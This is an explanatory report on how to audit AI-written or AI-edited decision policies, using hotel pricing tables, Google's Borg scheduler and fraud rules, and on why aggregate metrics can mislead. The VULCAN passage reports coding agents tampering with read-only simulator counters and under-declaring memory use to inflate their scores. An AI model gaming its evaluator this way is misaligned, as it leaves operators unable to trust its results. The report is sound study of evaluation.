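# Auditing decision policies written or edited by AI before they are deployed: who checks the audit, and with what evidence

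## What is a decision policy, and how does an AI agent come to write or edit one?

A decision policy specifies in advance which action to take in each situation. It can be a table, a set of rules, a computer program or a trained model. Hotels use decision policies to set room prices, banks to stop suspicious payments, and data centres to choose a machine for each incoming job. For a long time specialists wrote most of them by hand, but AI agents now write and edit them too. An agent here is a large language model (a system trained on text that can produce prose and code) with tools that let it run a program, read the result and try something else.

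A policy makes the same sort of decision thousands of times, often with nobody watching, so the organisation that uses it and the people it affects have good reason to find out how it behaves before it is deployed. This is hard because there is often no record of what a competent person would have done in each case.

### A price table for a hotel

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates a hotel that keeps its prices in a table, with one entry for each combination of time, rooms left and market conditions. Time and inventory have 30 divisions each and the market has 10, so the table has 9,000 entries. Each combination is a state, the price listed for it is the action, and the whole table is the policy, written a = π(s), where s is the state and a is the action.

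An episode is one complete run of decisions, here the sale of the hotel's rooms from the first day of booking to the last. Suppose the table gives a low price two months before the stay. Rooms sell quickly, so a month later the hotel has few left, and the next price comes from a different part of the table than it would have after a slow start. In a closed-loop test, each action helps determine the next state in this way. It takes less work to give the policy a fixed list of old states and check the action it chooses for each, but that test doesn't show how one action affects later states.

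A benchmark policy is an approved policy that other policies are compared with. Zhu and Chang's benchmark is a fixed rule that calculates the price with the highest immediate expected revenue against a reference rival, then raises the minimum price when rooms are selling ahead of plan. They don't claim it is the best possible rule, but a hotel might still want a new table to stay close to it because the managers understand it and have approved it.

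An expert action log records what a competent person or approved system did in each state. For example, an entry might show that on a certain date, with twelve rooms left and a strong market, the revenue manager charged $140. A checker who has a full log can compare the new table against it entry by entry, but otherwise has to find other evidence.

"Policy" can also mean an organisation's written rules, which causes confusion here. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a city-owned tourism company with more than 1,000 active pricing policies, typically PDFs or spreadsheets. A language model turns each document into a condition tree, a branching set of conditions in which every path ends in exactly one price. The company runs the tree rather than the document, so the tree is the decision policy. Six automatic checks block trees with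 faults such as missing fields, negative prices or contradictory rules, but none compares the tree with the meaning of the document. That is left to staff, who look over the tree before publication. Bringing in a new policy, including the staff review, now takes about one minute instead of twenty.

### Forms of policy, and what counts as an edit

A table is the easiest form of policy to read, since anyone can look up an entry. A rule set groups many states under a few conditions, and it can be added to a less readable system. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) uses language models to propose extra rules for a fraud detector without changing the detector itself. The detector gives each transaction a score from 0 to 1,000 and raises an alert when the score reaches a cut-off. The rules adjust the score but not the cut-off, and the user can remove them.

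A program computes the action from the state, and a short program can be as easy to read as a table. With a trained model, nobody writes down the mapping from state to action. In *SAGE* (2026), an agent writes and revises the code that builds a fraud classifier, and the classifier's behaviour then comes from the training data. Someone who reads the agent's code change cannot tell which payments the new classifier will flag.

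Generating a policy means producing a whole one, as the tourism company's model does from a document, while editing means changing part of an existing one. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, usually edits. Engineers mark the blocks of code that may be changed, and the model returns each change as a passage to find and its replacement (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). For very short programs, engineers can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

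An edit is easier to check than a new policy, up to a point, because the policy can be compared before and after the change. But in a closed loop, a small edit can also change how often the unedited parts of the policy are used. For example, raising the price in a few early entries of the hotel table may leave the hotel with more empty rooms in its last week, so that it uses some unedited entries far more often. Some systems also keep editing after release. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), one agent rates payments for risk while a second keeps updating a store of corrections that adjusts those ratings. A check before deployment would cover only the corrections in the store at that time.

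### The propose-and-score loop

Most agents reach a new policy by trial and error. Somebody supplies a starting policy and an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate policy and returns one or more scores. The agent proposes a change, the evaluator scores the result, and the candidate goes into a pool. The agent then receives some earlier candidates with their scores and proposes another change. In AlphaEvolve, engineers can also order test cases by difficulty, so weak candidates drop out before the tests that require the most computation.

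Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, give an unusually clear account of one such loop, for a simulated factory with three production lines and automated vehicles. The policy assigns products to lines, ranks transport tasks, sends out vehicles and decides when to charge them. Formally, the search is for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[S(π; ξ)],

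where S is the score of one simulated run and ξ stands for that run's chance events, such as the arrival of orders. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the simulator runs each candidate several times and takes the mean. It then replays the run with the lowest score and keeps a detailed record of events. A manager agent searches that record for bottlenecks and suggests several lines of revision, editing agents write the code for them in parallel, and the best new candidate replaces the current policy only if its mean score is higher. In the most successful of five attempts the mean rose from 62.49 to 78.61 out of 100. The winning policy then beat conventional schedulers on every one of 100 matched sets of chance events.

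The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures. Li and Li's score is a weighted sum of eight measures, with 40% of the weight on production efficiency, 30% on quality and cost, and 30% on the vehicles. The loop selects candidates only by their total score, so one that loses a little on quality and gains more on throughput will win. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on weights that people chose before the agent started.

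When a loop keeps the highest scorer out of many candidates, the winning score tends to overstate later performance because it partly reflects luck. The remedy is to score policies on held-out episodes, which are test runs that play no part in editing or selection. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) does this for a packing problem. The evaluator scores programs on 100 hidden sequences of items, while the agent knows only how such sequences are generated and has to create its own for practice.

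### Policies from the loop, and the checks before use

The best-documented case in live use is still AlphaEvolve's scheduling heuristic (a heuristic is a practical rule with no guarantee of finding the best answer). Google's scheduler, Borg, has to place each computing job on one of many machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has processor time free, that processor time goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a function of a few lines that ranks the machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

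−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take half of the processor capacity and a tenth of the memory scores −5.8. The function favours a balanced fit, which is roughly what one would want in order to avoid waste.

Novikov and colleagues report several checks. During the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. The team then tested the chosen function on recent data that the search had not used, found that it beat the function in production, and rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement,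 *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the function had by then run in production for over a year. The design also limited the damage a bad function could do. The function ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking would waste capacity but would not send a job to a machine that cannot run it. Few policies that set prices or judge applicants have a similar limit on the harm they can do.

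*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a University of Texas at Austin paper for an April 2027 conference, proposes much tighter limits on the agent, but first shows what happens without limits. In ten independent attempts, a coding agent wrote rules for cache eviction, the choice of what to discard when fast storage fills up. Four of the ten altered internal simulator counters that were meant to be read-only, and one contained a memory fault that the tests never triggered. In a separate search by the propose-and-score loop, several candidates, including the top scorer, declared 16 bytes of overhead per stored object but used up to 40. The simulated cache therefore held more than it had room for, which raised their scores.

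In Vulcan, the model writes only a small decision function, which either ranks candidates or computes a number, and developers keep control of everything around it. The model must write the function in Anvil, a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unbounded loops. Every valid Anvil program always finishes and has no memory faults or leaks, if the trusted library code it calls is sound. These guarantees cover execution but not the quality of the decisions, so a function that always discarded the most popular item would still satisfy them.

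Vulcan relies on tests to assess the quality of the decisions. One task was to decide when a job with a deadline should run on "spot" machines, which cloud providers rent out cheaply but can take back at any moment. The search scored candidates on a fixed 5% of 21,600 simulated cases, and the final test used all 21,600, so about 1,080 of the test cases had already guided the search. The resulting policy saved 4.9 times as much as the best hand-designed rule, and the model use cost $11. Results were more mixed for cache eviction, where Vulcan beat all nine rival methods in 2 of 32 settings and ranked among the top three in 13. All of these tests ran in simulators and on test machines.

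AlphaEvolve is now more widely used. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, lists new cache policies and a 20% cut in unnecessary writes by one of Google's databases, but gives very little detail on how these gains were checked. In July Google opened the agent to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, state that customers need to supply only a starting program and an evaluator. The page is the vendor's own and quotes satisfied customers, including FM Logistic, which reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing.

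Outside computing and logistics, there is little public evidence of AI agents writing or editing decision policies. The tourism company is the clearest pricing case from 2026, with 3,960 orders processed in six months. The fraud systems described above are research designs, and *SAGE* reports tests on four public datasets and one industrial one. In credit, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents an internship prototype that extracts rules from a lender's written policy and checks applications against them. The prototype caught most known exceptions in a small number of applications but raised some false alarms, and it is meant to support the staff who decide. For welfare benefits, no comparable case seems to be public. Organisations may well be using agents for such work without publishing anything, so the shortage of papers is weak evidence about how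 common the practice is.

### Why the expert's answers are often missing

Some tasks are new and have no expert. For example, no engineer has ever chosen, object by object, what a busy cache should discard. A computer can't just supply the ideal answers afterwards, either. Dwivedula and colleagues point out that the best action in such tasks is often intractable to compute at the moment of decision, because there are too many options, too little time, and important facts the system cannot observe.

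In other cases experts did decide, but nobody wrote down what they decided or what they knew. Even records that look good can have this gap, as the tourism company's did. Zhang and colleagues compared the system's unit prices with logged prices on a cleaned-up subset of orders and found a match in 85.2% of 2,598 instances. Some mismatches came from garbled text in screenshots. Others arose because a customer qualified for a discount by showing, for example, a military ID, which wasn't recorded in the order. The log contains the price but not the reason for it, so a mismatch may not be an error.

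Confidentiality is a third obstacle. A hotel's past pricing decisions are worth money to its rivals, and a lender's files contain other people's finances. The organisation may hold a good log that neither the agent nor an outside checker is allowed to see. Zhu and Chang's experiment imitates this situation by giving the agent only summaries of how its prices differ from the benchmark's.

The last reason is the hardest to address because better record-keeping does not help. A new policy takes different actions and so reaches different states. If the old manager never let the hotel get down to five rooms left a month ahead, the log has no entry for that state, but the new table may lead to it every week. An expert who is still available can say what they would do in the new states. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues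 (2026) use a separately trained "teacher" model in a similar role. They run each candidate program, sample the states it reaches, and get the teacher's action for each one. They count how often the program and the teacher agree, but choose the final program by its results because the teacher can also be wrong.

### Test, review and audit

A test runs the policy and measures something, such as mean revenue over 5,000 simulated episodes. In an internal review, people in the organisation read the results and the edit, then decide whether to release the edited policy. An audit is more demanding than either. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically against standards set beforehand. It ends in a finding that others can rely on. An organisation's own audit team can carry one out, but Verma and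 colleagues note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because practice differs between firms and firms rarely share the results.

The editing agent is the AI system that writes or changes the policy. The operator is the organisation that uses the policy and is responsible for it. The auditor checks the policy against stated criteria and reports on it. An auditor that does not belong to the operator is an outside auditor. In the scheduling case, Google was the operator, and it also built the editing agent, supplied the simulator and decided to release the policy. The published account describes good tests and a sensible decision, but no audit in Verma and colleagues' sense. JetBrains, a software company that uses AlphaEvolve, describes a similar arrangement on Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's page: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

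Zhu and Chang divide the work more finely. Their agent only proposes edits, and separate software validates them, scores them, selects a winner and audits it on held-out episodes. This keeps the agent from evaluating its own edits. However, the same two researchers designed every part, including the criteria, so the audit is separate from the agent but not independent of the people who set the agent's task.

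## Can an edited policy look right on average and still be wrong?

An edited policy can charge each price exactly as often as the approved policy does and still lose money by charging those prices at the wrong times. The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and Chang's hotel study of July 2026. An AI agent repaired a poor price table for a simulated hotel without seeing what the approved policy would charge in any particular state. The researchers then compared the repaired table and several rival repairs with the approved policy, and the ranking depended heavily on the measure.

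### How the agent edited the table

The simulator appears to be the one in Zhu and Chang's *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (May 2026). Two hotels with 100 rooms each sell rooms for a single date over 30 days. Each day, each hotel posts one of seven prices, from $100 to $220 in steps of $20. In an average market, about seven potential guests arrive per day, and each books a room at one of the hotels or at neither. The cheaper hotel attracts more of them.

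The main result is revenue per available room, which is the hotel's total revenue for the date divided by its number of rooms, including empty ones. The starting table set the price at $120 in all 9,000 entries. It filled 86% of the rooms and earned $102.75 per available room. The benchmark policy filled only 77%, but guests paid $141.31 on average, so it earned $108.75 per available room. The agent's task was to find which prices in the table to change.

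The editing agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released in April. It worked from a diagnostic report, for which the evaluator divided the table into 12 regions, a 2 × 2 × 3 grid over time, inventory and market, and summarised how each region's mix of prices differed from the benchmark's. A report might show, for instance, that the table set the price at $120 too often when few rooms were left and the market was strong. A region covers 750 entries on average, so the agent could tell roughly where the prices were wrong but not what any single entry should be.

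The agent did not see the benchmark's individual decisions or its code. It also had no revenue figures, no held-out results and no access to the simulator's settings. A validator rejected any proposal to change anything other than the prices in the table.

The agent made 125 runs of 20 steps, each starting from the $120 table. This gave 2,500 candidates, of which only 480 were distinct. Software then chose the candidate whose overall price mix was closest to the benchmark's on 500 training episodes, without using revenue. Zhu and Chang ran the chosen candidate and the policies it was compared with on the same 5,000 held-out episodes.

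### Three distances from the benchmark

The study's behavioural measures all use one formula. Let p_k be the share of decisions in which the edited policy charges price k, and q_k the benchmark's share for the same price. The distance is

D = Σ_k |p_k − q_k|.

D is 0 when each price makes up the same share of both policies' decisions, and 2 when the policies have no price in common. Half of D is the share of decisions that would have to change to make the two price mixes equal. Only the set of decisions used to calculate the shares varies.

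The pooled distance combines each policy's decisions from all 5,000 episodes and compares the two overall mixes. The episode distance compares the two mixes within each episode, with both policies facing the same random seed, and then averages the results. The reference-state distance compares the prices the two policies would charge in states the benchmark reaches in its own runs, so the edited policy's prices do not affect which states are tested.

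Two episodes are enough to show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the benchmark charges $120 every day in the first episode, when the market is weak, and $200 every day in the second, when it is strong. The edited policy does the reverse, charging $200 in the weak market and $120 in the strong one. Across both episodes, each policy charges $120 half the time and $200 half the time, so the pooled distance is |0.5 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. Within the first episode, the edited policy never charges $120 and always charges $200, so the distance is |0 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 2. The second episode also gives 2, so the episode distance is 2, the worst possible value. A hotel using this policy would have empty rooms in the weak month and sell out at too low a price in the strong one.

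The episode distance has a similar gap at a smaller scale. If the benchmark charges $120 for the first 15 days and $200 for the last 15, a policy that charges $200 for the first 15 and $120 for the last 15 has an episode distance of 0.

England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm is a well-known example of this kind of error outside AI. It estimated grades for students who had not sat their exams. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the exams regulator Ofqual prioritised reproducing each school's historical spread of grades over accuracy for individual students. The Royal Statistical Society reports that Ofqual had to abandon the algorithm because of "significant inconsistencies", and most grades went back to the teachers' estimates.

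### What the held-out episodes showed

The table gives the results for the main comparison, followed by three controls. Revenue is in dollars per available room, and the average price is what guests paid per room sold.

| Policy or editor | Revenue | Rooms filled | Average price | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Reference-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 102.75 | 85.6% | 120.00 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
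| Benchmark | 108.75 | 77.0% | 141.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic projection | 107.90 | 80.2% | 134.54 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree-search editor | 98.91 | 75.8% | 130.45 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language-model editor | 108.47 | 79.6% | 136.21 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Control: random regions | 93.90 | 73.7% | 127.41 | 0.090 | 0.883 | 0.680 |
| Control: guided regions | 99.70 | 75.1% | 132.67 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
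| Control: shuffled diagnostics | 94.30 | 72.5% | 130.03 | 0.294 | 0.919 | 1.485 |

The starting table is a convenient check on the formula because it has only one price, $120, so its distance from the benchmark depends only on how often the benchmark charges something else. If q is the share of days on which the benchmark charges $120, then D = 2(1 − q) on all three measures. A value of 1.153 means the benchmark charges $120 on about 42% of days, which is close to the 42.6% in the May paper.

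Tree search, which explores branching sequences of edits, came closest to the benchmark in the main comparison on both the pooled and the reference-state distance, but it earned $3.84 less per room than the crude table with $120 everywhere. An auditor who relied on either distance would have picked tree search as the best repair.

Tree search appears to have mistimed its prices. Zhu and Chang also calculated the distances in dollars, as the average amount one policy's prices would have to move to reproduce the other's mix. For tree search the pooled distance was $3.66, so its average posted price cannot have differed from the benchmark's by more than that. Yet its guests paid $10.86 less per room than the benchmark's. The average posted price counts every day equally, while the average price paid gives more weight to days with many bookings. Tree search must therefore have set more of its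 low prices on days with many bookings, and more of its high prices on days with few, than the benchmark did.

The edited policy's good reference-state distance is more surprising, because that measure does take account of the situation in which the policy charges each price. But the measure uses the benchmark's situations, and in its own runs the edited policy may rely on parts of the table that the test hardly covered.

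Tests of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems, lists it first among the reasons why tests on recorded drives give different results from closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for several driving systems. Across seven of them, distance from the recorded path predicted the closed-loop score poorly. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect because a smaller distance should go with better driving. A composite measure that included collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route predicted the score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. So a test on recorded states can be informative if it measures the right things, although seven or eight systems are very few.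 Even the composite ranked one cautious system third, but it came fifth in closed-loop driving, where it was penalised for being slow.

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), which concerns agents in a survival game, uses a small calculation to show that a routine can look better on a subtask but have a lower overall value. One routine succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so depleted that continuing from there is worth only 0.2. Another succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the player well supplied, so continuing is worth 0.5. The overall value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the first routine and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the second.

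The language-model editor's results were nearly the opposite of tree search's. It earned $108.47, and a paired comparison on the same 5,000 episodes put it $0.28 below the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from $0.69 below to $0.15 above. It also had the lowest episode distance of any edited table. But its reference-state distance was 1.197, worse than the starting table's. Half that distance is the minimum rate of disagreement, so the edited table would charge a different price in at least about 60% of the states that the benchmark visits. Zhu and Chang suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the agent, which had only regional summaries, moved high and low prices between regions in a way that worked over a whole episode without reproducing the benchmark's individual decisions.

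### Why good revenue does not settle the matter

In this study, revenue separates the repairs that worked from those that didn't. But revenue alone isn't enough for an audit, because a good result can also come from behaviour that the organisation didn't want.

Zhu and Chang's *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026) gives an example from simulated advertising auctions. An expert policy spreads a budget over many opportunities to bid. A policy that imitates it cannot see how much of the budget is left, so it always makes the expert's most probable bid. The imitation achieved a value of 0.475 per step, close to the expert's 0.482, but its mix of bids was 0.355 away from the expert's. It chose the middle bid 60% of the time, compared with 43% for the expert. Whether this matters depends on why the organisation wanted the expert's behaviour. If it wanted that behaviour because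 managers understand it, the loss won't show up in the revenue figure.

The figure may also leave out costs. The language-model editor's table came close to the benchmark's revenue partly by filling more rooms at lower prices. If each occupied room cost $20 to service, the table's shortfall would grow from $0.28 to about $0.81 per available room. The ranking at the top would stay the same, but it would be harder to call the table "close to the benchmark".

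Behavioural averages can also hide weak regions. One pricing policy in the same May paper had an overall distance of 0.024 from the benchmark, but the distance was 0.064 in early states with few rooms left. A targeted repair improved one weak region but made the overall match worse, so Zhu and Chang did not adopt it. They propose a stricter test, which a policy passes only if the gap in results is below a tolerance and the behavioural distance is too, both overall and in each chosen group of states. They leave the tolerances to the user, who should preferably set them before seeing the results.

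### Did the diagnostic feedback help?

Zhu and Chang argue that the language model turned the diagnostic reports into a better policy. The first comparison is with the diagnostic projection, a simple baseline that applies the reports directly to the table. It earned $107.90, closing 86% of the revenue gap between the starting table and the benchmark. The language-model editor closed 95%, an extra $0.57 per room. The clearer gain was in behaviour, where the episode distance fell from 0.685 to 0.609.

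An organisation could reasonably prefer the projection. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) found a stronger case for fixed formulas in a simulation of loneliness in a population. A language model diagnosed the situation, and simple formulas then made small, capped changes to the policy. This did better than letting the model change the policy freely, which left people slightly lonelier than never changing it. The comparison used only four random seeds.

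To find out whether search alone could explain the hotel result, Zhu and Chang ran two tree-search programs that proposed edits without a language model. Both had the same kind of report, editing rules and selection criterion, and each completed 2,461 of the 2,500 evaluations allowed. One picked regions at random and earned $93.90. The other used the diagnostics to pick regions and earned $99.70. Their pooled distances, 0.090 and 0.074, were the best in the study, so they did very well on the selection criterion and still lost money. This is decent evidence that blind search was not enough, but not that the job requires a language model, given how well the projection did.

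The shuffled-diagnostic control is a placebo test. The agent received a report in the usual format, but with findings about one region of the table listed under another. The software still used the true diagnostics to choose the winner. The resulting table had a pooled distance of 0.294, only slightly worse than the real editor's 0.266, but it earned $94.30 and its episode distance rose to 0.919. An auditor who saw only the pooled distance could hardly have distinguished this table from the one built on true reports.

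With real reports, the editor earned $105.50 per room after only five restarts, $11.20 more than the placebo earned after 10. This comparison matters because the full run gave the real editor more chances to succeed, with 125 restarts and 2,500 model calls against the placebo's 10 restarts and 200 calls. Even the best of the five placebo batches, which Zhu and Chang picked out after seeing the held-out results, earned only $102.60.

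The placebo can't measure the benefit of true reports over no reports. The shuffled reports gave wrong directions, and the agent ended up with much less revenue than the table it started with. This suggests that the agent acted on what it read, but false information can do more harm than missing information. A further run with the diagnostics removed would have helped measure that benefit.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, studied a larger model from the same DeepSeek family as it chose training settings for a physics model. They reassigned the scores of earlier attempts and asked for the next proposal again. The proposals shifted in all 18 cases, and by more than when the researchers only rewrote the numbers in another notation. The model was sensitive to which attempt had which score, but the test did not show that its reactions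 improved the result.

A larger placebo test of feedback found little benefit. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two language models write tests for computer programs over several rounds. Real feedback showed which known faults each earlier test had caught. The placebo kept the number of caught faults but scrambled the links between tests and faults. On 114 tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 0.13 percentage points with one model and lost by 0.50 with the other. On 138 further tasks, its advantages were 1.99 and 0.28 points, but the larger one disappeared after the researchers matched the number of usable tests. Liang and colleagues regard the benefit of detailed feedback as unresolved. Their placebo, unlike the hotel's, still showed the model its overall progress accurately, which may partly explain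 why the two studies' results differ. An auditor shouldn't assume from the hotel study that feedback improves an agent's performance in another system.

### One simulator and one main run

The confidence interval around the language-model editor's revenue accounts for chance variation in the 5,000 held-out episodes, but not in the editing. Zhu and Chang ran the full search once and could not fix the DeepSeek service's random seed. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results still varied at temperature zero in sets of ten identical runs. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), eight repeats of one model-guided search, with the same starting samples and search seed, gave different scores on 23 of 120 tasks.

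The number of restarts matters too. The hotel editor's revenue was $105.50 after 5 restarts, $106.62 after 25 to 75, and $108.47 after 100 to 125. Up to 75 restarts, the projection earned more than the editor. The selection criterion did not use revenue, so the later winner was not guaranteed to earn more than the earlier one, and a second full run might select a different candidate. Zhu and Chang later checked several other criteria, including some that used revenue, and all of them picked the same candidate. This is reassuring about the choice within that run but doesn't show what another run would produce.

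In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three model-guided search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first when each method was judged by its best of 40 runs. A ranking of editors from one main run, such as the hotel study's, may therefore depend on how many attempts each editor had.

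Closeness to a benchmark is desirable only when the benchmark suits the situation. The benchmark may not be the best possible rule, and a policy that improves on it will also have a positive distance from it. In the capacity test from *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, Zhu and Chang gave the learning hotel 120 rooms while its rival kept 100. A policy that copied the rival's pricing earned $91.28 per room. A policy that could depart slightly from that pricing earned $92.05, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.13 to $1.40 for the improvement.

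All of the hotel results also come from one synthetic market and one kind of policy, a table. The model is no longer current. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an updated version of the small model has replaced the April preview and overtaken the company's larger model on independent tests. A newer agent might well produce a better table, but the measures would still conflict because of how they average decisions, regardless of who made the edit.

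### The evaluator could run the benchmark

Zhu and Chang describe their problem as policy editing without a record of expert actions, but only the editing agent lacked one. The evaluator could run the benchmark without limit, and needed it to calculate the distances, write the agent's diagnostic reports and select the winner. An organisation with no approved policy to run as a benchmark could not do most of this.

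| Measure in the hotel study | What the auditor needs | What remains if no benchmark can be run |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, rooms filled, average price | The edited policy and a simulator | All three figures, but without a target |
| Paired revenue gap to the benchmark | Both policies on the same episodes | Only a gap to some other policy, such as the one before the edit |
| Pooled distance | The benchmark's overall price mix | Nothing, unless old records contain that mix |
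| Episode distance | The benchmark's actions on the same episodes | Nothing |
| Reference-state distance | The benchmark's states and its action in each | Nothing, unless a full action log exists |
| Regional diagnostic reports | The benchmark's price mix in each region | Nothing, unless old records can supply it |
| Shuffled-diagnostic placebo | True diagnostics to shuffle | A similar test on whatever feedback the agent does receive |

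A good expert action log would restore the reference-state distance, but not the episode distance for new episodes. Judging a policy by how often it matches the log entry by entry can also mislead when the expert knew something the policy cannot see. In the first of the two May papers, Zhu and Chang trained a model to predict a rival hotel's price without knowing how many rooms the rival had left. Always choosing the most likely price matched the rival 78% of the time, while drawing prices at random from the predicted mix matched it 70% of the time. But the random draws came closer to the rival's overall price mix, with a distance of 0.018 against 0.032.

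If the hotel's auditor had been unable to run the benchmark, a revenue comparison with the starting table would still have shown that tree search, both search controls and the placebo earned less, and that the projection and the language-model editor earned more. But the auditor would not have known that $108.47 was close to what an approved policy earns, or that the new table disagreed with that policy in most of the states where the two could be compared. The agent would also have had no diagnostic reports to work from, so it might not have produced that table at all.

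## What can the auditor compare the policy with when no expert's decisions were recorded?

An operator with no expert action log and no benchmark policy to run usually still has the version of the policy it used before the edit. It may also have outcome records, some written rules, and staff who could decide a sample of cases afresh. None of these fully replaces an expert log, so an auditor will normally need several of them.

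### Differences from the last approved version

With a table, comparing versions is simple: a program lists every entry whose action changed. Suppose an editing agent changed 600 of the 9,000 entries in a hotel's price table, and the auditor has time to review 60 of them properly. A plain random sample would consist mostly of entries that the hotel hardly ever uses. It is better to give each changed entry a weight

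w = f × h,

where f is how often the new policy reaches the entry and h is the harm a wrong price there would do. The auditor then draws entries with probability proportional to w. In this invented example, f counts visits per 1,000 episodes.

| Changed entries | Visits to each (f) | Harm per visit if wrong (h) | Total weight of group | Expected share of 60 random draws | Expected share of 60 weighted draws |
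|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in common states | 60 | $50 | 150,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 150 in less common states | 12 | $100 | 180,000 | 15 | 24 |
| 400 in rare states | 0.5 | $600 | 120,000 | 40 | 16 |

If all 600 changes were wrong, the hotel would lose $450,000 over 1,000 episodes, or $450 per episode. The share of weighted draws that are wrong estimates the fraction of that $450 the hotel would actually lose. If three of 60 draws were wrong, the estimated loss would be 5% of $450, or about $22 per episode. If none were wrong, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the loss is no more than about $22 per episode.

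The visit counts should come from test runs of the new policy, because an edit changes which states come up. The auditor should also review any unchanged entries that the hotel now uses much more often. If a single error would be very serious, the auditor should review every changed entry, because estimates of f are poor for rare states.

Programs and trained models have no entries to list, so the auditor can instead run both versions on the same large set of states and keep the states where their actions differ. This will miss any difference outside that set.

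A list of differences shows where the policy changed but not whether it improved, and it omits any fault that both versions share. If an agent makes fifty small edits and the reviewer compares each version only with the one before, the policy can drift far from any version a person has examined as a whole. The reviewer can detect this drift by also comparing each new version with one fixed older version.

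### Scoring the changes when both outcomes are known

In a few tasks, the auditor can tell from the records what each version of the policy would have earned. A small investor's order hardly moves a share price, so the recorded price shows the result of buying as well as of staying out. In *Agent Policy-Value Audit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used recorded prices this way to compare a language-model trading agent with a fixed rule. They found that even when a new policy earns more than the old one, the gain can be misleading.

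The test covered 723 earnings announcements by 44 American consumer companies. For each one, the agent and the rule could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. The agent departed from the rule 310 times and earned 15.2 basis points more per announcement (a basis point is 0.01%). In 294 of those departures, the rule stayed out and the agent bet on a rise. But the shares the rule stayed out of rose by 67 basis points on average, so the same number of bets on a rise, placed at random among those shares, would also have been expected to make money.

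The audit therefore builds a benchmark from the agent's own decisions. It keeps the number of each kind of change, such as "stay out" to "bet on a rise", and deals those changes out at random among the announcements where the rule had taken the same starting position. Let V be the agent's gain over the rule and C the average gain from the random assignments. The value of the agent's choice of announcements is

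S = V − C = 15.2 − 25.8 = −10.6 basis points.

The agent chose slightly worse than chance, but this could easily be bad luck, since 32% of the random assignments did no better. The study was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. In simulations of agents with no skill, a plain test of V against zero had a false positive rate of 11.6% instead of the intended 5%, while the audit's rate was 5.3%.

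Even an operator that would be happy with any gain ought to know if the gain came from betting more often in a rising market, because markets also fall. In this case, a charge of 40 basis points per position turned the gain into a loss of 1.2.

The method works only if the payoff of every possible action is known and the actions do not affect the outcomes. The hotel's records meet neither condition, because a different price would have brought different bookings and left a different number of rooms to sell. With a good simulator, an auditor could randomly reassign the agent's price changes among entries that had the same old price, then simulate the resulting tables. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they note that their audit does not directly cover policies whose actions change later states.

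### Outcomes that nobody ever sees

Records of decisions about people rarely show what would have happened under the other decision. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, where a label is a recorded outcome. In their bail example, nobody can observe whether a defendant would fail to return to court unless a judge releases the defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm's bail decisions with judges' decisions.

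In an invented example, the old policy accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them defaulted, a rate of 5%. The new policy would accept 500 of those 600, including 20 who defaulted, and 100 applicants whom the old policy refused. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have defaulted, so the new policy's default rate could be anything from 3.3% (20/600) to 20% (120/600).

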